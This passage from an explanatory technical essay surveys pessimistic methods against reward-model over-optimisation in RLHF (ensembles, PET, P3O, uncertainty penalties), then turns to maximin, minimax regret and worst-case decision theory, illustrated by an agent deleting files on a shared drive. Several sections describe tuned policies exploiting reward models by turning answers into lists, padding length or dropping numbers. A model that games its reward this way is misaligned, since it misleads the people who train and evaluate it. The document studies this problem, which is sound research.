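predicts the choices as well as possible. Finally, they adjust the language model to raise its average score, usually with an algorithm called PPO that makes many small changes. They often add a KL penalty λ, with the imitating model as the reference policy. A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original model is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64.

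Because of the optimizer's curse, both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then used it to judge the tuned policy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more data reduced this over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

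The effect is easy to see when answers are either right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a small language model's answers to school maths problems. As the number of answers to choose from grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers.

### Several reward models instead of one

A designer can train several reward models and let the adversary choose among them. Coste and colleagues usually trained five on the same comparisons, with only the random seeds differing. Most had 44 million parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model that supplied the preferences had 7 billion. In some runs the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human judges often disagree about that much. They optimised the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the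 variance. (The formula with the price β covers all three rules.)

With best-of-n sampling and n as high as 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages don't show how much better the answers were, because a gold score has no natural zero. Selecting answers by the ensemble's minimum score or with the variance penalty produced no over-optimisation. Selecting by the mean score did when labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the mean.

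With PPO, pessimism, using either the minimum or the variance penalty, reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty of λ = 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a KL penalty of λ = 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models from the same run.

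The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the untuned policy. Each ensemble has five separately pretrained members, and n is 64 for summaries and 32 for helpful answers.

| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model | Lowest score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
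| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful answers | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful answers | 3 billion | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

The minimum always beat a single model, but it beat the mean only once, with the smallest reward models on summaries. This may be because the minimum discards four of the five scores, which makes it noisier than the mean. If the answers' true values and each model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 for one model, 0.91 for the mean of five and 0.83 for the lowest of five. The minimum is also lower on average, but lowering every answer's score equally doesn't change which answer wins. The minimum has an advantage when individual models occasionally make very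 large overestimates, which may be what the noisy labels caused in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one reward model with three output heads instead, and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But the heads share the rest of the network, so they probably have more mistakes in common than separate models would.

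### Errors that every member shares

Even separately pretrained reward models can be wrong in the same way. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a policy for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons, where people had preferred lists no more often than they had rejected them. In another task, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When they rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

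All five members rewarded these habits, so taking the lowest score wouldn't have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members give usefully different scores to borderline answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

Ensembles did limit the damage. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, the researchers reduced the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.025. The evaluator's score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 with the mean of five separately pretrained ones. The extra pessimism of subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean made the result worse here, with a score of 0.64 at the lighter penalty.

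### Training the reward model as the adversary

The adversary can also alter a reward model instead of choosing from a fixed list. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and solves

$$\min_{r}\left[U(\pi_r, r) - U(\pi_{\text{ref}}, r) + \beta\, L(r)\right],$$

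where $\pi_r$ is the best-of-n policy for r, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons. In each round, best-of-n sampling finds answers that the current reward model rates highly. The adversary then lowers their scores relative to the reference policy's answers, and pays β for each unit of lost accuracy. It can cheaply mark down an answer unlike anything people preferred, but marking down an answer similar to many that they preferred costs more. Since only the difference from the reference policy counts, the reward model's arbitrary zero doesn't matter.

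Xu and colleagues then used PPO to tune a policy on the finished reward model. They used another language model to compare the policy's summaries of online posts with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
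| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, has the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary", which fairly describes this result because the pessimistic reward prevented the collapse without a KL penalty, and adding one made the policy worse. But PET's advantage over ordinary tuning with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points. In direct comparisons with six other methods, the judge preferred PET's summaries between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

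PET did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary tuning and 95.0 for the best alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO tunes the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers had cut the training data for this task to about a quarter of its usual size, which may have left more overestimates for PET to correct.

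PET also raised the win rate of best-of-n summaries, from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. The ordinary reward model's results were still improving at 128 samples, so this test may have stopped before over-optimisation began.

Xu and colleagues prove that PET's best-of-n policy falls short of any best-of-n policy the data cover by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of comparisons. They assume that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of reward functions the adversary may choose from. The theorem doesn't apply to the policy tuned with PPO, which moved 114 nats from the reference, while best-of-64 allows only 3.2. The case for dropping the KL penalty therefore rests on experiments on two tasks, with models of about a billion parameters.

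### When no single score fits people's preferences

A reward model represents people's preferences with a single score for each answer, but those preferences may be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) or may differ between people. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a preference function p(y, y′), the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′. The uncertainty set contains every preference function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. The policy is trained to win against a rival policy, and an adversary picks both the rival and the preference function.

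This adversary can force the policy to give answers that nobody has evaluated. Suppose there are three possible answers. People always prefer y₁ to y₂, but nobody has compared y₃ with anything. If the policy gives y₃ with probability q and y₁ otherwise, the adversary can hold its win rate to q/2 by having the rival give y₃ and supposing that people always prefer y₃. It can also hold the win rate to (1 − q)/2 by having the rival give y₁ and supposing that people always prefer y₁ to y₃. The policy can guarantee a win rate of at most 1/4, and to do so it must set q = 1/2, giving the unevaluated answer half the time. With ordinary rewards, a pessimistic agent would assign y₃ a low score and avoid it.

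Gupta and colleagues address this by limiting the rival to answers that the data cover well. In the example, this leaves y₁ and y₂, so the policy always gives y₁. They prove that people would prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered policy at least half the time, minus an allowance for how much the preference functions in the set disagree on the data. Their practical algorithm, P3O, only approximates this solution. It updates the policy and the adversary's preference model in turn, and penalises the adversary's model for departing from the original. A variant, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

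The table shows how often a language model judge chose the pessimistic policy's answers over those of three other methods. REINFORCE is ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model, and Nash-EMA uses a preference model without pessimism.

| Method and task | Against DPO | Against REINFORCE | Against Nash-EMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3O, summaries | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| PRPO, summaries | 60% | 58% | 58% |
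| P3O, helpful answers | 69% | 54% | 33% |
| PRPO, helpful answers | 62% | 46% | 24% |

Pessimism clearly helped with summaries, but on helpfulness P3O and PRPO both lost heavily to Nash-EMA, and PRPO also lost narrowly to REINFORCE. Nash-EMA's answers were nearly 50% longer, and more than half of them were lists. When the researchers asked the judge to consider concision too, P3O and PRPO won by a large margin. Which method is better therefore depends on whether people want the longer answers, and a judge that favours length as the preference model does can't determine that.

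The summaries also show that a policy's distance from its reference is a poor measure of over-optimisation. REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy, measured in nats, than P3O and PRPO did, but of the three, only its summaries became too long. The pessimistic policies had changed in other ways that the judge preferred.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues used a penalty that needs only one reward model. They trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared error from each answer's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples, the largest number they tried. They trained the predictor on answers to school maths problems, so the other two sets of problems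 are unfamiliar to it.

| Problems | Reward only: best, at 512 | Reward and penalty: best, at 512 | Penalty only: best, at 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The combined score beat the reward model in every column. But on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary-looking answer worked even better, because the reward model was unreliable enough there that using its scores made the selection worse.

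Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Familiarity may be less useful on tasks where good answers look less alike.

Miao and colleagues also penalise unusual answers during tuning. They first train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help it predict people's preferences. In the remaining features, answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the original policy's answers. They found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, and proved that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space.

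Other methods let the adversary choose from an explicit set of rewards. Ahmed, Wang and Wang optimise DPO for the worst reward in an uncertainty set that depends on the data, and show that developers can get the robust policy by fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* describes another adversarial method, which needs fewer computing resources than a full ensemble, and reports better results on dialogue and summaries in evaluations that involved people.

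### What theory says about fixed data

Tuning on a fixed set of human comparisons is a case of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must choose a policy from existing data and can't try anything out. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain how pessimism helps. Suppose the agent must choose one action. Its estimate of action a's reward is $\hat r(a)$, and with high probability every estimate is within Γ(a) of the true reward r(a). A pessimistic agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest value of $\hat r(a) - \Gamma(a)$. If the best action is a*, then

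$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \leq r(a^*) - [\hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a)] \leq r(a^*) - [\hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*)] \leq 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The pessimistic agent's shortfall therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best action. A greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest estimate, lacks this guarantee because it may choose a poor action that looked good by chance in a few records. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. In a class of linear problems, their pessimistic method comes as close to the best policy as any method can in the worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

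*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that when an agent chooses a single action using a fixed dataset, pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules can all be minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Near-optimal performance in the worst case is therefore not enough reason to prefer pessimism to the other two.

Suppose, for example, that one action is worth 1 point, 99 others are worth nothing, and each observation has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic agent subtracts 3.5 standard errors from each estimate.

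| Observations | Greedy agent finds the good action | Pessimistic agent finds the good action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 of the good action, 1 of each other | Almost never | 99.96% of the time |
| 1 of the good action, 10,000 of each other | 84% of the time | 0.6% of the time |

Pessimism works very well when the data cover the good action well, but very badly when they cover only the bad ones well. Tuning a chatbot usually resembles the top row. People have compared answers from a reasonably good language model, so decent answers resemble the data, but a search can find many strange answers that nobody has judged. If the best answers are unlike anything in the data, the case is closer to the bottom row, and pessimism will keep the policy from finding them.

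*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the trade-off as fewer overestimates but more underestimates. It also shows that staying close to the policy that generated the data is a special case of pessimism based on uncertainty. This helps explain how PET's policy could move 114 nats from its reference and still write good summaries. A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference, including those that the human comparisons support.

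### When the pessimistic score was worth using

Pessimism helped most when the optimisation was strong and the reward model was weak, for example when labels were noisy, comparisons were few, or the KL penalty was small or absent. A heavier KL penalty keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model scores accurately, so pessimism has fewer errors to correct. If a designer can use several separately pretrained reward models, their mean is a better starting point than their minimum, unless one model sometimes badly overrates an answer.

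The uncertainty estimate has to be high specifically where the reward model is wrong, rather than for anything unusual. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the predictor to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's. With 512 samples of school maths answers, the best accuracy for any mix of reward and penalty dropped from 81.0% to 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than a simple one, probably because it reproduced the features with about half the error and so was too accurate on unusual answers to detect them.

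It matters how uncertain the reward model is, as well as where it is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training data record only which answer won, so a choice that judges would make 51% of the time looks the same as one they would make 99% of the time. As a result, the reward model's confidence may be misleading. They suggest keeping a record of how confident the judges were and training on it with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the result.

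Better confidence figures still won't help developers detect a habit that every reward model favours, such as turning answers into lists. To detect it, developers need people to compare some of the tuned policy's own answers. Collecting new comparisons during training costs more than using a fixed set, but it provides judgements on the unusual answers the policy has started to give.

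## Recognise when pessimism has misled the agent

In the chatbot experiments, researchers could tell when pessimism had hurt a policy because a gold reward model or some other judge scored its answers. Most designers don't have such a judge, but they can still check a finished worst-case policy against what they believe, using the scores and probabilities they already have.

### Work out the implied prior

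The quickest check is to find the probabilities under which the chosen policy would have the highest expected value. On the shared drive, C has the highest expected value only if G1 has a probability of at most 1/6. A designer whose evidence supports 0.8 doesn't believe that, and loses 6.2 points of expected value by choosing C. In a larger problem, the double oracle method already produces such probabilities, because the maximin policy is a best reply to the adversary's final mixture of goals.

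John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) gives a case that this check would catch. Someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that starts the next day, so they would have to fly. Because the plane might crash, maximin picks the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Suppose the excellent job is worth 100, the poor job 99 and death 0. The New York job then has the higher expected value only if the chance of a crash is above 1%, and hardly any air traveller believes it is that high.

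Harsanyi adds that people choose probabilities even when they decline to state them. Someone who would rather bet $100 on a candidate winning than on the candidate losing is acting as though the candidate has at least an even chance. On this view, following maximin amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one. This is right about someone who would turn down Chicago however good the job was, since they are acting as though the plane were certain to crash. But a single choice can imply much less, and in the job example any probability above 1% is enough. The prior behind any one choice may therefore be quite believable, so the designer has to calculate it.

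A defender of the worst-case choice can answer this check with evidence of a real opponent. If a saboteur will target whichever flight the person books, the airline's safety record doesn't show how risky the flight is. Without such evidence, the designer should use a smaller set of priors. If every prior in that set puts the chance of a crash at one in 10,000 or less, the Chicago job's lowest expected score is 99.99, and the person takes it. Switching to minimax regret doesn't help, because it also picks New York. The New York job has a regret of 1 if the plane would have landed safely, and the Chicago job has a regret of 99 if it crashes.

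### Rawls's conditions for using maximin

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls argued that they would choose as if an enemy would assign their place, though without believing in one. But in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the book Harsanyi reviewed, Rawls (1999) agrees that maximin is not a good general guide to choice under uncertainty. It suits only situations with three special features, and neither the job offers nor the shared drive has all three.

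| Feature | Job offers | Shared drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities are unknown or very unreliable | No, airlines have long safety records | No, the evidence supports 0.8 |
| The chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | No, the Chicago job is far more attractive | No, A could earn 9 points more than C |
| The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept | Yes, death | No, the worst outcome is a loss of 4 points |

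Rawls can therefore reply that the job example isn't a case for maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* reports that Rawls later gave unreliable probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two features. It defends maximin with a choice Rawls discusses, in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1. With n at 100, maximin gives up a chance of 100 to be sure of at least 0.01, which looks absurd unless the person needs 0.01 to stay alive.

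In that case, the numbers no longer measure what the person wants, because the step from 0 to 0.01 is the difference between death and life. If the scores reflect this, maximising expected value can also lead to the safe option. Harsanyi claims that this holds generally, and that maximin gives reasonable answers only when its choice has close to the highest expected value. He seems right about two of Rawls's three features. Caring little about extra gains and finding some outcomes unacceptable both concern how much outcomes matter, so a designer can include them in the scores. That leaves unreliable probabilities as a reason to use an adversary, although Rawls came to treat them as the least important of the three.

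In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty from the principle that a fair society puts its worst-off members first, and he defends the principle independently of the rule. The principle could apply to an agent that serves several people, but not to one with a single owner.

### Look for a hopeless goal

Suppose the designer adds a candidate goal, G3, under which only the storage bill matters. The bill is large and deleting files barely reduces it, so every action scores badly.

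| Action | G1 | G2 | G3 | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −4 | −10 | −10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −11 | −11 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −12 | −12 | 9 |

Maximin now picks A, even if the probability of G3 is one in a billion. Adding G3 has moved the agent from the mildest deletion to the most drastic one. The scores under G1 and G2 now hardly affect the choice. A's score under G2 could fall from −4 to −9, and maximin would still pick A.

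A designer can find a goal like this by removing the candidates one at a time and solving the problem again. Maximin still picks A when G1 or G2 is removed, but it picks C when G3 is removed. The designer should then ask how likely G3 is and how much the agent can improve its score under G3, which here is by 2 points at most. The adversary that kept choosing unsolvable mazes had the same fault, because it focused on cases where the agent could do little to improve its score.

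In Harsanyi's main objection to Rawls's theory of justice, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first would give the drug to the patient with cancer. Rawls answered that the principle was meant for large questions, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that a country faces the same choice when it decides which several hundred thousand patients to treat first.

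Rawls considered an even starker version, in which a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies in *A Theory of Justice* that such cases can't arise in practice, because the other principles of justice and a competitive economy exclude them. An agent that searches thousands of plans has no such protection, and may well find a plan that sacrifices a great deal under the likely goals for a tiny gain under a hopeless one.

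Minimax regret over single actions still picks B, because the three actions score nearly the same under G3. Limiting G3's probability also works. The agent goes back to C if the adversary may choose only priors that give G3 a probability below 50%. The designer should also check where zero sits on G3's scale, since adding 13 points to all its scores has the same effect. The choice of A is sound only if a rival really can impose G3, because then the agent can't do better than −10.

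### Test what the adversary could not change

An adversary can attack only what the designer has treated as uncertain. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims examined three papers that applied worst-case methods to monetary policy. The methods guarded against errors in the coefficients of equations that describe the economy near its normal state. Sims thought economists were ignorant of two much more important things.

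One was whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run. There was weak evidence for each. One of the three papers ruled out any long-run effect. The other two used a model that had one, but they treated output above its normal level as just as undesirable as output below it, so the effect could hardly matter. The other gap was the danger that falling prices might escape the central bank's control. Once interest rates are close to zero the bank can't cut them much further, and the price level comes to depend on the government's budget. All three papers left out both the lower limit on interest rates and the budget. (The US Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in 2008.)

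Sims uses the problem behind Brainard's rule to show how the form of a model can hide the larger error. Suppose, as before, that doubt about a policy's effect means the policymaker should do only 80% of what would otherwise be right. The target is normally 10 but is now 11. Ignoring the doubt would put the policy at 11, while the best choice is 8.8. Economists often write such models in terms of departures from normal, so the 80% applies only to the extra 1, and the policy comes out at 10.8. The policymaker appears to have allowed for uncertainty but has lowered the policy by 0.2 instead of 2.2, less than a tenth of the correction needed.

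The same thing could happen on the shared drive. Suppose the designer lets the probability of G1 range from 0.75 to 0.85 and finds that A is best throughout, with an expected score that stays within 0.7 points of 7.2. These scores assume that the owner can recover deleted files from a backup. If there is no backup and A scores −40 under G2, its expected score at p = 0.8 is zero, and B is better. Designers should therefore list what they have held fixed and check how much each assumption could change the scores. They may need to shrink the set of possibilities the adversary can choose from in one direction and widen it in another. If a rival can reach the backup, the adversary should be able to remove it too.

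Sims wants economists to keep worst-case calculations as a way of examining beliefs, but not as a replacement for having any. A calculation can suggest a prior that a decision-maker finds plausible on reflection and that leads to a very different decision. If the implied prior makes no sense, the decision-maker should discard the result. Sims also doubted some economists' claim that these methods are easier to compute than explicit probabilities, because Glenn Rudebusch had already used probabilities to study several kinds of uncertainty in equally large monetary models.

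Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), later separated two doubts that robust control had tended to treat as one. An agent may doubt the probabilities it gives to its models, or it may doubt that any of the models is right. They found that axioms other theorists had based on Hansen and Sargent's earlier work describe the first doubt. In the shared drive example, a designer who doubts the figure of 0.8 needs a set of priors, while one who doubts the scores of G1 and G2 needs an adversary that can change them. Separating the doubts makes it easier to see what an adversary doesn't change, but somebody still has to think of the missing backup.

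### Find out why doing nothing wins

Harsanyi writes that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or marry, because any of these might end badly. But staying at home might end badly too. His job example rules out that possibility by assuming that the person has no chance of dying soon except in a plane crash. Maximin recommends the dull New York job because this assumption makes it safe. Without the assumption, the worst outcome of either job is death, and maximin gives no reason to prefer New York.

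When an agent keeps choosing to do nothing, the designer should check how doing nothing got its score. Suppose every deletion on the shared drive loses an extra 2 points under G2, because the owner would have to sort out what had gone. The G2 scores are then −6 for A, −2 for B and −1 for C. If leaving the drive alone scores zero under both goals, maximin picks that. Now suppose the drive is nearly full, and everyone's work will stop unless the agent deletes something. If that harm lowers the score for leaving the drive alone to −5 under both goals, maximin picks C, so the agent had done nothing only because nobody had counted the harm of a full drive.

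If the score for doing nothing seems right, the designer can try another acceptable outcome as the reference point. An agent whose choice follows the reference point around, as it did on the original scores, isn't responding to the goals. Paralysis is particularly hard to escape if the agent also refuses to give up any points for information, because it may never learn that acting was safe. (Frantic activity can be a symptom as well, as with the interest-rate rules that destabilised the economy they were meant to protect.)

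Minimax regret over single actions picks B in both versions of the example, because it counts the points the agent misses by holding back. Doing nothing is easier to defend if someone is trying to provoke the agent into acting, as when a rival forges messages saying the files are junk.

### Compare the guarantee with its cost

A policy may pass all these checks and still give up too much expected score for a better worst case. The optimisation researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called this loss the price of robustness in a 2004 paper of that name. A designer can see it by listing each policy's worst score beside its expected score.

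In Sniedovich's example, someone must choose how well to protect a public facility from natural disasters. The table gives the cost of protection plus damage in millions of dollars, and the averages treat the five scenarios as equally likely.

| Protection | Worst cost | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 6.4 |
| Low | 15 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 14 | 6.2 |
| High | 13 | 7.4 |
| Very high | 12 | 12.0 |

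The worst-case rule picks very high protection. Moving from low to medium protection lowers the worst cost by $1 million and raises the average cost by $0.2 million. Moving from high to very high also lowers the worst cost by $1 million, but raises the average by $4.6 million. If we treat the cost of caution as an insurance premium, as Sniedovich suggests, that last step is terrible insurance. Choosing it also implies a very pessimistic prior, because very high protection has a lower average cost than high protection only if the worst disaster has a probability above 6/7.

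Hodges and Lehmann proposed a rule in 1952 that uses this trade-off. The designer decides how far the worst case may fall below the best guarantee, then picks the policy with the best average among those that qualify. With an allowance of $2 million, the rule picks medium protection. On the shared drive at p = 0.8, moving from C to B lowers the guarantee by 1 point and raises the expected value by 3.8, while moving from B to A lowers the guarantee by 4 more points and adds only 2.4. A designer who faces no opponent may still want A, but B provides most of the gain in expected value for a small loss in the guarantee.

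Bertsimas and Sim reduce the performance lost to pessimism by limiting how many things can go wrong at once. Suppose the agent cleans 20 drives for 20 different owners, each with an independent 20% chance that G2 is right. If an adversary can choose G2 for every drive, A guarantees −80 points, B 0 and C 20. But G2 is right on more than eight drives only about 1% of the time. If the adversary can choose G2 for at most eight drives, A guarantees 88 points, B 72 and C 20.

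The limit of eight works because the owners' wishes are independent. If one person owned all 20 drives, G2 would be right on all of them or none, and the limit would exclude the case that worries the designer. The limit also doesn't hold for a rival who can forge messages about every drive, and full pessimism may be justified against that rival.
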